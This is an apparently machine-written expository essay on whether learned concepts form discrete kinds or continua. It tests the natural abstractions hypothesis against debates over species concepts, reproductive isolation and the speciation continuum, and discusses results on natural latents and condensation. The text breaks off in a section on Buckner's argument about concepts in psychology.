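# Do learned concepts form discrete kinds or continua? The species problem as a test case

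## What is being asked, and the biology it is tested on

A concept is whatever a learner uses to group things or sum them up, such as tree, greenish warbler or temperature. People and trained computer systems form most of their concepts from experience. Two learners with similar experience often form concepts that apply to nearly the same things, but it is less clear whether they share one concept or hold two similar ones. Philosophers discuss a related question about natural kinds, which are categories that correspond to real structure in the world rather than to human convention. Biologists have argued for more than a century over whether species are separate kinds or divisions that people impose on a continuum.

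The greenish warbler, a small songbird that breeds across much of Asia, shows how the question comes up. The British Trust for Ornithology, in *Two-barred Greenish Warbler*, describes the eastern form as very similar to the greenish warbler and only recently split from it. According to *Two-barred Warbler*, on the site Historical Rare Birds, the first seven British records of the eastern form were counted as a subspecies. The form was first treated as a full species in Britain at the start of 2018, when the national records committee adopted an international checklist.

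A birdwatcher who learned to identify the greenish warbler in 2010 and another who learned in 2020 may agree about birds from western Siberia but disagree about one from eastern Siberia. The first calls it a greenish warbler and the second does not, yet neither has misjudged the bird. They may therefore have two different concepts. There could be many more, since the eastern birds grade southward into other populations and a third birdwatcher might draw the line somewhere along the way. The same doubt applies to the concept of a tree. Two people can both know what a tree is and still disagree about a tall shrub, and it is hard to tell from this whether they have slightly different concepts or share one concept and disagree about a hard case.

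Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, expect such near-copies to be rare. *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, sets out this view, which John Wentworth developed. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different learners should arrive at because it helps predict many other things. The discreteness claim is that the concepts most learners use are approximately separate from one another. If so, a rough indication of a human concept is enough to pick it out, because no other concept a learner would use is close to it. If near-copies are common, an AI system could learn one that matches the human concept in every example so far but differs in some new case that matters.

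### Three senses of "discrete"

"Discrete" has at least three meanings in these debates. It can mean that the items learners classify fall into clusters, with few or no items in the gaps between them. It can mean that category membership is sharp, so every item is clearly inside or clearly outside. Or it can mean that the concepts themselves are separate, so no learner uses a concept that is almost the same as another natural one. The discreteness claim is about this third meaning, and evidence about gaps or membership does not settle it.

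Concepts can be separate even when the things they describe vary smoothly. Erik and colleagues use the example of a rotating gear. One learner might track the gear's temperature, *T*, and its rotational velocity, *ω*. Another could in principle track only a combination of them, *aT* + *bω*, for some numbers *a* and *b*. Small changes in *a* and *b* give a continuous family of combinations, each of which keeps slightly different information about the gear. According to the discreteness claim, most learners use temperature and rotational velocity rather than these combinations. Temperature itself still varies continuously, and nobody expects gears to fall into a hot cluster and a cold cluster. Erik and colleagues add that the separation between concepts is only approximate. Learners with different values or surroundings may do best with slightly different versions of a concept, but the claim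 is that these differences are too small for one natural abstraction to blend into the next.

Gaps between clusters do not guarantee that every item clearly belongs to one of them, either. Irwin, Bensch and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution and Dispersal of Large Haploblocks in a Superspecies*, compared the genomes of 257 greenish warblers at about a million variable sites. The sample included 59 newly sampled birds from central Siberia, where the western and eastern forms meet. On a plot of overall genetic similarity, 58 of the 59 fell into two well-separated clusters. The remaining bird fell in the wide gap between them and does not clearly belong to either. Its chromosomes showed that one parent was an eastern bird and the other a first-generation hybrid.

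Membership in a concept can also be perfectly sharp when countless other concepts differ from it only slightly. Mallet, Seixas and Thawornwattana (2022), in *Species, Concepts of*, describe a rule of thumb for animals and other organisms whose cells have nuclei: specimens belong to the same species if a short stretch of their mitochondrial DNA is more than 97% similar. Any specimen compared with a reference specimen either passes or fails. A threshold of 96% or 98% would be just as sharp but would produce a different set of species in some groups, so the rule's sharpness is no reason to prefer 97%.

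### Gene flow and reproductive isolation

Species are a useful test of the discreteness claim because many people have classified the same organisms, often with different aims, and because anyone can compare those classifications with the organisms' genes. Most of the argument depends on gene flow, the movement of genes between populations, which usually happens when an individual moves into another population and breeds there. Populations that exchange many genes tend to stay alike. When they exchange few, they can diverge through genetic drift and adaptation.

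Reproductive isolation is the degree to which two populations fail to exchange genes when they meet. Westram, Stankowski and colleagues (2022), in *What is reproductive isolation?*, turn this into a quantity. They take neutral alleles, gene variants that make no difference to survival or breeding, and compare the rate at which these pass between two populations with the rate one would expect if no genetic differences stood in the way. In the simplest case there are two populations, few migrants, and a neutral gene that is not linked to any gene under selection. The ratio of the two rates is then

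*m*ₑ / *m* = *W*₀ × *W*₁ × *W*₂ × …

Here *m* is the actual rate of migration and *m*ₑ is the effective rate, taking the genetic barrier into account. *W*₀ is the average breeding success of immigrants relative to residents, *W*₁ that of first-generation hybrids, *W*₂ that of the offspring of hybrids and residents, and so on. If *W*₀ and *W*₁ are both 0.5, *W*₂ is 0.8, and all later values are 1, the product is 0.2, so neutral genes cross the barrier at a fifth of the rate they would without it.

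An inherited preference for different habitats counts as reproductive isolation under this definition, but a mountain range separating two populations does not, because the barrier has nothing to do with their genes.

Biologists do not all use the term "reproductive isolation" in this way. Westram and colleagues examined 231 speciation researchers' answers to the question of what reproductive isolation is. Forty-two per cent mentioned only patterns of interbreeding, 30% only levels of gene flow, and 17% both. Almost none described it as a quantity, and most described either a feature that a pair of populations has or lacks, or the complete absence of hybrids or gene flow. This causes a small difficulty, because many of the same biologists define species by reproductive isolation, and a feature that comes in degrees needs a threshold before it can be used to sort anything into kinds.

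### Rival species concepts

A species concept is a rule for what makes a group of organisms one species. The morphological concept, in the form that Mallet and colleagues trace to Darwin, relies on gaps in visible form. For Darwin, a species differed from a well-marked variety only because the intermediates around it had died out, while living intermediates still connected the variety to its relatives. On this view, the difference between variety and species is a matter of history and degree.

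Sorting animals by appearance can split one species or merge two. Females of the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio dardanus* come in several patterns, each of which mimics a different bad-tasting butterfly. Observers in the wild saw that these females all belong to one breeding population, though by looks alone they could pass for several species. In the 1930s the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky studied the opposite case, fruit flies that nobody could tell apart by appearance but that rarely or never interbred.

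Dobzhansky and the ornithologist Ernst Mayr drew on such cases for the biological species concept, which defines a species as a group of populations that interbreed with one another and are reproductively isolated from other such groups. Under this definition, the swallowtail forms are one species and the look-alike flies are more than one. The definition does not apply to asexual organisms, and Dobzhansky accepted that these could not have species. Yet the bdelloid rotifers, which are microscopic asexual animals, fall into clusters that taxonomists can recognise, probably because competition has eliminated the intermediates.

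Oaks are the standard example of organisms that two concepts classify differently. Some kinds of oak hybridise often where they grow together, yet remain recognisably distinct. The biological concept, read strictly, would merge them into one species. In 1976 the biologist Leigh Van Valen used oaks to argue for an ecological concept, under which a species is a group of organisms that occupies its own niche, or way of living in its surroundings. Under this concept, the oaks stay separate species however many genes they exchange.

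Phylogenetic concepts rely on descent instead. One version requires a species to be monophyletic, meaning it consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. But as Mallet and colleagues point out, monophyletic groups are nested at every level of the tree of life, so monophyly alone does not determine which level is the species. Another version defines a species as the smallest population that differs from all others in some fixed, inherited character, which sets the species at a low level. Many *Heliconius* butterfly species have more than 30 geographic subspecies, all easy to tell apart. Where such forms interbreed freely along their boundaries, the biological concept puts them in one species, while a strict search for fixed differences would make each of them a species.

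Biologists have used the word "species" both for a group that interbreeds and for a group that shares a niche. These are not near-copies of one concept, and each might be a good concept in its own right. So the fact that competent biologists have grouped the same organisms in incompatible ways is weaker evidence than it first seems against the idea that learners settle on the same concepts. Near-copies would be more likely to arise if biologists all accepted the biological concept but disagreed about how much isolation it requires, and there is some room for that disagreement. For distinct populations that live in the same place, Mallet and colleagues mention a possible working limit, which would count them as separate species if hybridisation moves genes between them at less than about 1% per generation. It is not clear why a limit of 2% would be any less natural.

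### What the species problem is a problem about

By 2005 biologists had put forward at least 24 named species concepts. De Queiroz (2005), in *Different species problems and their resolution*, argues that much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one "species problem": what species are, what processes produce them, and how to find their limits in practice.

De Queiroz finds that all the modern definitions of species, openly or not, treat a species as a separately evolving metapopulation lineage. A metapopulation is a set of connected local populations, and a lineage is a population followed through time. The definitions conflict because each adds a further requirement, such as reproductive isolation, a distinct niche, monophyly or a fixed difference in form. Diverging lineages commonly acquire these properties at different times, so biologists who require different ones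 will count different numbers of species in the same organisms. De Queiroz proposes dropping these requirements from the definition and using the properties as evidence that two lineages have separated.

The processes that hold a species together, however, need not be the same in every group. Interbreeding may be the main process in one group, and natural selection, shared ancestry or the constraints of bodily development in another. De Queiroz adopts a suggestion from the biologist Massimo Pigliucci, who compared "species" with Wittgenstein's example of "game". Chess, baseball and synchronised swimming share no single set of features that makes them all games, but their features overlap from case to case. Similarly, several combinations of processes might each be enough to bind organisms into a lineage.

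Biologists must still decide in practice where one species stops and the next begins. De Queiroz treats every named species as a hypothesis, open to correction by new data and better methods. Two taxonomists who agree on what a species is can still draw different boundaries, because they have different specimens or analyse them differently. Similarly, any two learners whose categories do not quite match may have different concepts or imperfect estimates of the same concept, and the mismatch alone does not show which.

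Mallet and colleagues argue that the proposal sidesteps the problem, since it does not say where along the continuum of diverging lineages a species begins. They also think terms such as "evolutionary independence" mean little when the populations hybridise. De Queiroz replies to the first objection that no extra threshold is necessary, because any lineage that evolves separately is already a species. But the difficulty then seems to be deciding when lineages are separate. De Queiroz grants that separation can be partial and that it depends on the time scale, so that populations with no contact over a few years may exchange genes over hundreds or thousands. Whether such populations count as one lineage or two is then a question of degree, even for people who share the definition.

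Much of the evidence about partial separation comes from hybrid zones and ring species. A hybrid zone is a region where two distinct populations meet and produce offspring of mixed ancestry. A ring species is a chain of populations around a barrier in which neighboring populations interbreed, but the two at the ends rarely or never do where they meet. Greenish warblers form such a ring around the Tibetan Plateau. There is a clear boundary between the two end forms in central Siberia, but one form changes into the other much more gradually along the longer southern route.

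## The view that learned concepts form a discrete set

In 2021 Wentworth explained the discreteness claim with the example of a tree. A mind may or may not use the concept of a tree, but he expected no other natural abstraction to lie arbitrarily close to it. The claim allows minds to have different concepts. Someone who grew up on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, and people who live with snow may have several finer ones. But if two people both have an intuitive notion of snow, Wentworth did not expect their notions to be only slightly different.

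People give slightly different definitions of the same word, but Wentworth thinks this matters little, because the brain does not represent a word's meaning as a verbal definition. When people first looked at wood under a microscope and found that it consists of cells, they thought they had learned something new about trees, not that trees were something else and they had been looking at "cell-trees" all along. On this view, the two birdwatchers who disagree about an eastern warbler may define the bird differently but share one concept of it.

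Erik and colleagues treat discreteness as one in a series of claims. The first is that most learners draw their abstractions from the same fairly small pool of information. Many learners might track how fast a gear turns or how hot it is, but none tracks the exact motion of one atom inside it. Learners could still blend speed and temperature in endless ways, so discreteness has to be a separate claim. The next claim is that general-purpose learners can learn any natural abstraction once they need it. Otherwise, people and AI systems could each have a discrete set of concepts and share very few of them.

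### Learning words from a few examples

Wentworth's main argument for discreteness is that people learn words quickly. A child can often work out what "dog" means from one to five examples. Suppose a concept is a rule that answers yes or no for every possible picture, and each picture is one megabyte, or 8 million bits. There are then 2^8,000,000 possible pictures. A rule can give either answer for each picture, so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to that number. One labelled picture eliminates half of the rules, and five leave one in 32. To single out one rule from the whole set, the child would need a label for every possible picture.

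Wentworth and Lorell (2025) conclude in *Natural Latents* that a child must do nearly all the work of identifying a word's possible meanings before hearing the word. Presumably the child does this by noticing patterns in the world. A child learning "dog" has not seen the same dogs as its parents, so these must be patterns that people can find in different samples.

The argument shows that people consider very few candidate meanings, or at least strongly prefer some to others. It is weaker evidence for gaps between the candidates. Suppose a child already knew that a tree is a woody plant above some minimum height, and only had to learn the height. The candidate meanings would form a continuum, but a few well-chosen examples could narrow the height to within a metre or so, and the child would then agree with its parents about nearly every plant. Language could work this way even if no two speakers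 had exactly the same concept.

### The clustering argument

A critic of Wentworth's claim compared concepts with the palette a computer uses to compress a picture. Suppose the computer has to redraw a 256-by-256-pixel photograph of a dog with only 100 colours and as little error as possible. The best palette changes slightly if the photographer moves or photographs a similar dog instead. It also changes if the computer measures colour differences on another scale. The analogy suggests that concepts vary slightly with each learner's values, senses and experience.

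Defenders of this view can reply that small differences are compatible with a short list of options. For example, a set of points might form six clumps, in two rows of three. One clustering algorithm may find all six clumps, another may find only the two rows or only the three columns, and a poor one may put everything into a single group. Two algorithms that both find six clumps will place the centres slightly differently and may disagree about a few points. But we would not expect a whole series of intermediate groupings between the two rows and the six clumps.

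There is a mathematical reason to expect learned concepts to form a discrete set. Many clustering algorithms assign each point to the nearest centre, move each centre to the average position of its points, and repeat these two steps until nothing changes. The groups and the centres depend on each other, just as we seem to need to know which animals are dogs to find out what dogs are like, and the reverse. Two different equations with two unknowns often have a few isolated solutions, and a clustering algorithm similarly tends to settle on one of a few groupings, depending on where it starts.

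All of this depends on the points forming clumps. If they were spread evenly around a circle and the algorithm had to divide them into three groups, rotating any solution slightly would give another that was just as good. The colours in the photograph are closer to this case, since many shade into one another. So the clustering argument gives a reason to expect learners to form separate concepts where the items fall into groups, but not in every domain. Biologists have long argued about whether organisms fall into groups.

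### Organisms that live in the same place

*More on species. Part 1* (Coyne, 2011) defends the view that species are discrete groups, drawing on *Speciation*, a book by Jerry Coyne and Allen Orr. The birds, insects, mammals and most of the plants in any one patch of forest fall into a limited number of groups that observers can recognise objectively. Blackbirds do not blur into starlings, or starlings into sparrows, and field guides depend on such distinctions.

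The argument goes back to Dobzhansky and Mayr. In 1937 Dobzhansky wrote that if people assembled as many living individuals as they could, the variation among them would form many separate distributions, with few or no intermediates, rather than a single continuous one. His examples included the house cat and the lion, which no series of living animals connects.

Coyne and Orr explain these gaps by reproductive isolation. Populations that live apart evolve in different directions, and barriers to interbreeding usually arise as a by-product. The populations may come to prefer different habitats or mates, or their genes may no longer work well together, so hybrids die or, like mules, are sterile. If the populations later spread into the same area, the barriers stop them from merging. Coyne says that we can see that species are discrete only where they live together, and he takes this as a clue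 that reproductive isolation explains why they are discrete.

This is a claim about gaps between organisms, whereas Wentworth's is about gaps between concepts, but it supplies the premise the clustering argument needs. If there is a wide gap between blackbirds and starlings, a hundred naturalists could use slightly different rules to tell them apart and still sort every bird in the forest the same way.

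Coyne accepts several limits. Like Dobzhansky, he leaves out asexual organisms, and he finds the biological species concept somewhat subjective when two groups exchange a few genes. The concept is also hard to apply to populations that never meet, such as elk and red deer. If such populations are bred in a zoo, inviable or sterile offspring, as from Indian and African elephants, are strong evidence of two species. Fertile offspring prove little, because confinement may break down barriers that would operate in the wild. Unlike Dobzhansky, Coyne considers genera and families less discrete than species. One reader of his post pointed out that living organisms together with all their extinct ancestors would form a continuum.

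The gaps Coyne describes are therefore between sexually reproducing species in one place at one time. A naturalist who has worked in only one forest may have an unambiguous concept of a local bird but several equally good ways to extend it to birds elsewhere.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell have tried to find conditions that guarantee agreement between learners. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Their models make the same predictions about two parts of it, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may contain different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that an agent uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell want to know when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

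The first condition is mediation. A latent variable Λ mediates between the two parts if they are independent for anyone who knows its value:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

When a die has an unknown bias, earlier rolls help predict later ones because they give evidence about the bias. They don't help someone who already knows the bias, so the bias mediates between the rolls.

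The second condition is redundancy, which means that either part alone determines the latent variable Λ, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly redundant, since one can tell it from any small patch of the bicycle. Exact redundancy is rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also use an approximate version, which requires only that *H*(Λ | *X*ᵢ), the average uncertainty about Λ after seeing one part, is at most a small number of bits, *ε*.

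A natural latent meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two chunks of the gas some distance apart each give a precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is approximately redundant. It also mediates between the chunks, because the chaotic motion of the particles destroys other connections between them. To someone who knows the temperature, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting the other.

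Natural latents do not always exist. With three flips of a biased coin, the bias mediates between the flips, but a single flip gives very little information about it. With 1,000 flips divided into two batches of 500, each batch gives a good estimate of the bias, which is then an approximate natural latent.

The central theorem is that a mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, meaning that they are independent once Λ is fixed, and Λ′ is redundant, meaning that it can be calculated from either one alone. With Λ fixed, anything calculated from *X*₁ alone is independent of anything calculated from *X*₂ alone. Since Λ′ can be calculated both ways, it must be independent of itself, which is possible only if it has exactly one value for each value of Λ.

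When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up. If *ε*ₘ is the error in mediation and *ε*ᵣ the error in redundancy, then

*H*(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ *ε*ₘ + 2*ε*ᵣ

Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and records the median result, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The median is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. The two medians usually match, except mainly when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median remain after seeing the second batch. The bias mediates exactly, so by the theorem it determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

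The median is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the two batches. Even if Carol knows that heads came up more often in both, she would still expect about 900 heads in the second after seeing 900 in the first.

One consequence of the theorem is uniqueness. If two variables are both natural latents over the same parts, each mediates and each is redundant, so each determines the other. They carry the same information and differ at most in how they label it, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

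The other is guaranteed translation, which means that if Alice's latent variable is natural, it is a function of whatever mediator Bob uses. Bob might track every particle in the first chunk of gas, for example, and one could still work out Alice's temperature from that. The guarantee holds only for natural latents. Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially mediates, so the guarantee requires Alice's variable to be a function of each part alone, which is the redundancy condition. Translation from Alice's variable to Bob's may fail, because his can contain a great deal that hers does not.

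### One latent for each way of dividing the world

In the exact case, uniqueness means that no second natural latent over the same two parts carries slightly different information. As with the gear's temperature, this does not require gaps between items. In the approximate case, such near-copies can exist, but only within the error bound, which resembles the small ambiguity that Erik and colleagues allow for.

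The theorem, however, gives only one natural latent for each way of dividing the world into parts. If the parts are patches of the gear, each patch gives an estimate of both the temperature *T* and the rotational velocity *ω*, so the natural latent is the pair. Neither *T* alone nor a single blend, such as *T* + *ω* in suitable units, is a natural latent over these patches, because neither accounts for everything the patches share. But someone who tracked both *T* + *ω* and *T* − *ω* would have exactly the same information as someone who tracked *T* and *ω*, and so would have the same latent by the theorem's standard. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer temperature and velocity to a pair of blends.

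Erik and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2023, before the current version of the theorem. They found that the mathematics defined all the redundant information at once, without dividing it into separate concepts, and that none of the results showed that concepts are discrete. Wentworth basically agreed that several of the main claims lacked support from theorems.

A learner can separate the concepts by comparing different ways of dividing up the world. Suppose two cylinders of gas have pistons of the same size that push against each other and have come to rest. The gases have the same pressure but may have different temperatures. Among chunks of gas within one cylinder, the natural latent includes both pressure and temperature. Between the two cylinders, it is pressure alone, so a learner who considers both divisions has a reason to treat pressure as a separate concept. The gear's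 temperature and speed might be separated in a similar way, since the gear could share its temperature with the axle and its speed, up to a fixed ratio, with another gear that it turns.

But this requires Alice and Bob to divide the world in the same ways, and Wentworth and Lorell assume that they can agree on a division. Erik and colleagues show why this assumption matters with an example of two particles on a line. The particles are always on the same side of zero, so either particle's position reveals the side, which makes the side redundant information. Physicists could equally describe the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The centre of mass still shows which side they are on, but the distance does not, since it is 2 both for particles at 3 and 5 and for particles at −5 and −3. Changing the description removes the redundancy without changing the particles.

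Wentworth replied that the universe comes with a preferred division because physical influences are local. He argued that it would make little sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and that how one describes the inside of each patch does not affect the information that patches share. One of his critics objected that physicists often describe a large number of particles by their common centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which seems reasonable. The critic added that many small changes of variable, each confined to a neighbourhood, can add up to one that involves many variables if the neighbourhoods overlap.

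Locality may well be enough to divide a gas into parts, but it gives less guidance about birds. If the parts are the song, plumage and genes of one bird, a natural latent over them might be the group it belongs to. Hybrids test this, because their genes do not all indicate the same group. If the parts are instead large random samples of birds from one group, the latent would be the general characteristics of that group. This second division assumes that someone has already decided which birds to sample.

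### Whether real learners meet the conditions

Alice and Bob also need to make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that when agents' predictions are only approximately the same, mixing in a very small amount of a different distribution can be enough to undermine the guarantee. This is a significant weakness because two real learners will almost never make identical predictions.

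Erik and colleagues also point out that information theory ignores how much computation a task requires. Some functions used in cryptography are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. A message and its scrambled form carry the same information, so in principle each determines the other, but someone who has only the scrambled form cannot recover the message. Similarly, Alice's concept could be a function of Bob's even if no one could translate his into hers. Wentworth fully agreed with this criticism.

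He also agreed that much of the earlier mathematics applied only in the limit of infinite distance, whereas people use concepts at finite distances. A gear's rotational velocity matters to someone standing a few feet away, but from another galaxy it is lost in noise. Erik and colleagues therefore wonder whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or blend smoothly into one another. If they blend, learners operating at slightly different scales might do best with slightly different concepts.

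Learners may not use a natural latent even where one exists, but Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect that they often will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the parts, so it suits a system that must predict with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that is redundant across the parts, so it suits a system that must not depend too heavily on any one input. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes a related idea about trained networks, the multitask hypothesis. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, so the range of representations a network could use should narrow as it learns more tasks. That narrower range could still be continuous.

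*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that natural latents are an important source of agreement between learners, but not that they determine which concepts a given learner will use or how well those concepts survive a change in the learner's design or objective. Learners might agree because they face similar pressures, just as sharks and dolphins evolved a similar shape. Squid and octopuses, which are also aquatic predators but have no backbone, evolved a very different shape.

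### Clusters and the choice of a similarity space

One commenter on that post objected that whether items form a cluster depends on how one measures similarity. Colours that are close together when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may not be close in hue, saturation and lightness. Natural clusters would then require a natural space in which to measure similarity, and it is unclear where that space would come from.

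Another participant replied that research on natural abstractions usually relies on information theory, which does not need such a space. Reversibly relabeling the values of either of two variables does not change the information they share. As an example, the participant showed a scatter of dots drawn at random from a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions, then distorted by a smooth, reversible warp until no clusters were visible. The shortest rule for describing the dots was still that each came from one of two sources. Anyone who found this rule could guess fairly well which source a dot came from, and the participant expected the same two sources to be recoverable after almost any other reversible distortion.

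If this is right, two concepts can be separate even when there are no gaps between the items and some items are hard to assign. But the reply still needs a standard for which rule counts as shortest, because a smooth, reversible warp can also turn a mixture of two bell curves into a single bell curve. To someone who saw only the warped version, one source would seem the simplest description.

A second kind of evidence would help. Suppose the dots are birds, their positions represent plumage, and birds from the two sources also sing differently. Plumage and song then share information about the source, and no reversible distortion of the plumage measurements can remove that shared information. The reasoning behind natural latents is similar, and it fits the fact that one can recognise a dog from its face, its bark or its genome.

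The reply does not remove the dependence on how one divides the world into parts. The warp moves each dot according to its own position only. In the two-particle example, the redundancy disappears because the new variables combine both particles.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) comes closest to supplying the missing theorem. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions at a time, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations, the equations belong in a separate notebook with both tags. A single compressed notebook would take the least space overall, but the clerk would have to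 fetch all of it for every question.

In the mathematical version, the answers to the questions are the "given variables" and the notebooks are latent variables, each of which contributes to a particular set of given variables. The total for a group of given variables is the sum of the information in every latent that contributes to at least one of them, counting only what each latent adds to the more widely shared ones. This total cannot be lower than the information in the group itself. A perfect condensation is a set of latents that reaches this minimum for every group.

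*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) applies this to 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters arranged in two pairs. All four clusters have roughly the same shape, which can be round or stretched along either diagonal. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does well on the sequence as a whole but badly on most smaller groups of points. A model with separate latents for the common shape, the centre of each pair and the centre of each cluster does much better. It is still not perfect, because a single point gives only a rough idea of its cluster's centre.

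Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same given variables agree piece by piece. For any set of those variables, the latents in one condensation that contribute to every variable in the set together determine the matching latents in the other, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang show that the uniqueness of natural latents is a special case, in which a single latent accounts for everything the variables share.

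The concepts in a perfect condensation are discrete in one sense. With three given variables, there are only seven sets of variables that a latent could contribute to, so there can be at most seven latents, and another perfect condensation cannot have slightly different versions of the resulting concepts. Kirchner (2026) argues in *Elementary Condensation*, roughly, that there is a right answer to what the concepts in the data are, and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will find it.

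Even so, the theorem leaves open whether the gear's temperature counts as a separate concept, because that depends on what else the learner has to predict. Condensation merges any latents that contribute to exactly the same given variables. If the given variables are only patches of the gear, temperature and velocity end up in one latent, and blends of the two are as good as before. Temperature and velocity separate if the learner also has to predict a thermometer on the axle and the speed of a second gear, because the thermometer depends only on temperature and the second gear's speed only on velocity.

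Demski makes a similar point about the theory in general, that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. He therefore prefers to treat the given variables as questions that interest the learner. He adds that good condensations do not always exist, even approximately, and that the theory does not account for how much computation is required. Eisenstat's more general theorem covers imperfect condensations, but it has to allow for information that leaks from one concept into its neighbours.

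*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025), from outside this research programme, proves a comparable result. A learner can identify the hidden concepts behind a set of classes if the classes are diverse enough, without assuming what type of concepts they are. If the classes are not diverse enough overall, the learner can still identify some of the concepts from local comparisons between classes. Here too, the guarantee depends on learners having something in common, in this case a sufficiently diverse set of classes.

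Condensation thus supplies a kind of theorem that work on natural abstractions lacked in 2023. Like the result about hidden concepts, it applies only to learners who already share the relevant variables or classes. It is unclear how closely people or trained networks fit that description, or what happens when two learners want answers to slightly different questions. If their best condensations also differ only slightly, each learner could end up with a near-copy of the other's concepts.

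## The view that concepts shade into one another

Many doubts about the discreteness claim start from gradual change. If one species turns into two by small steps, or a beginner's concept slowly becomes an expert's, there may be no point at which a new kind begins. Darwin argued this for species, and others have since made similar arguments about concepts.

### Darwin's continuum

Many naturalists of Darwin's time classed two animals as different species if they could not cross, or if their hybrids died or could not breed. Darwin thought this a poor definition, as Mallet (2008) explains in *Hybridization, ecological races and the nature of species*. Some individuals are sterile with members of their own species, and some plants cannot fertilise themselves. Yet hybrids between species of fuchsia, petunia or rhododendron are often completely fertile. Some crosses work only with a female of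 one species and a male of the other, not the reverse. Because sterility was so erratic, Darwin doubted that it existed to keep species apart.

Darwin used gaps in form to distinguish species from varieties. On this view, a variety can become a species without any special process, because the same natural selection that produces varieties eventually leaves a gap between two of them.

Mayr disagreed. In 1942 he described species as separated by "bridgeless gaps". Some insects and fish seemed to be exceptions because they formed ecological races, populations of one species that live in the same region but use different habitats or food. Mayr argued that the differences between such races might come from their surroundings rather than their genes, or that the races were really full species that had diverged while living apart. He considered hybrids between species an unusual breakdown of the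 barriers between them, mainly due to human disturbance.

Mallet argues that newer genetic data undermine these explanations. In insects and vertebrates, a series runs from ecological races, through species that still hybridise, to species that no longer cross. Its intermediate stages occur within single localities as well as across continents. Mallet adds that a continuum would help biologists in arguments with creationists, though this benefit is not evidence that one exists.

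This conflicts less with Coyne's view than it seems. Mallet thinks biologists disagree little about which species live in any one place, and he credits Mayr's generation with seeing that the interesting step in speciation is when two forms become able to live side by side. He and Coyne would agree that the blackbirds and starlings in a wood are separate species. The continuum consists of *pairs* of populations, some with a wide gap between them, some with a narrow one and some with none. So there may be no natural point at which two populations start to count as two species, even though blackbirds are easy to tell from anything else in the wood.

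### The speciation continuum

Biologists often call this series the speciation continuum. Stankowski and Ravinet (2021), in *Defining the speciation continuum*, found that 93 papers had used the term in their title or abstract, but that researchers did not agree on what it meant. They asked 243 people who study speciation what a pair's position on the continuum directly shows, and let them choose more than one answer. Of the 228 who replied to this question, 69% chose the strength of reproductive isolation, 57% the progress of speciation and 50% the level of genetic divergence. Respondents gave 40 different combinations of answers, and the most common made up only 15% of replies.

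Stankowski and Ravinet propose to define the continuum by reproductive isolation alone:

*RI* = 1 − *m*ₑ / *m*

In the earlier example, where *m*ₑ / *m* was 0.2, *RI* is 0.8. They leave out the other measures because the measures do not reliably rise together. A few genes can isolate two populations strongly while the rest of their genomes remain alike, and differences in appearance or way of life are only weakly related to isolation.

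Stankowski and Ravinet warn against arranging present-day pairs in order of isolation and treating the result as the history of a single pair. They liken this to a method ecologists used to study how plants colonise bare ground after a glacier retreats. The ecologists compared sites that had been free of ice for different lengths of time, assuming that the younger sites would come to look like the older ones. Later data showed that differences between the sites had led them to develop in different ways.

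Populations can also take different routes to the same level of isolation, and they can lose isolation as well as gain it. Some pairs of stickleback populations merged again after a sudden change in their environment. In one simulation study, partial isolation was the best outcome for the populations under a wide range of conditions, so many partly isolated pairs may never become fully isolated. Researchers have to follow the same populations over time to see the process, which they can do in laboratory experiments.

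The warning weakens one part of Mallet's case. Even if every degree of isolation exists today, a given pair need not have passed slowly through all of them. In some models, isolation rises very suddenly once several weak barriers start to act together. But the claim that there is no natural threshold for species requires only that some pairs fall just above and just below any threshold one sets, however those pairs got there.

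Stankowski and Ravinet think that one point on the scale, complete isolation (*RI* = 1), is not arbitrary. It makes sense as an endpoint for people who study how isolation evolves, but as a rule for naming species it would merge the oaks and many other organisms that biologists normally keep apart. A continuous scale can therefore have a natural cut-off that is not the one people want.

### Buckner's argument from species to psychology

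Buckner, in *Transitional Gradation in the Mind*, applies similar reasoning to the study of concepts. The philosopher Edouard Machery had argued that concepts are too varied to be a natural kind, and that psychologists should study prototypes, exemplars and theories instead. A prototype is a summary of the features typical of a category, and an exemplar is a remembered instance of it. Buckner replies that these narrower types are not natural kinds either, and that psychologists would have very little left to study if they had to give up every category that is not a natural kind.

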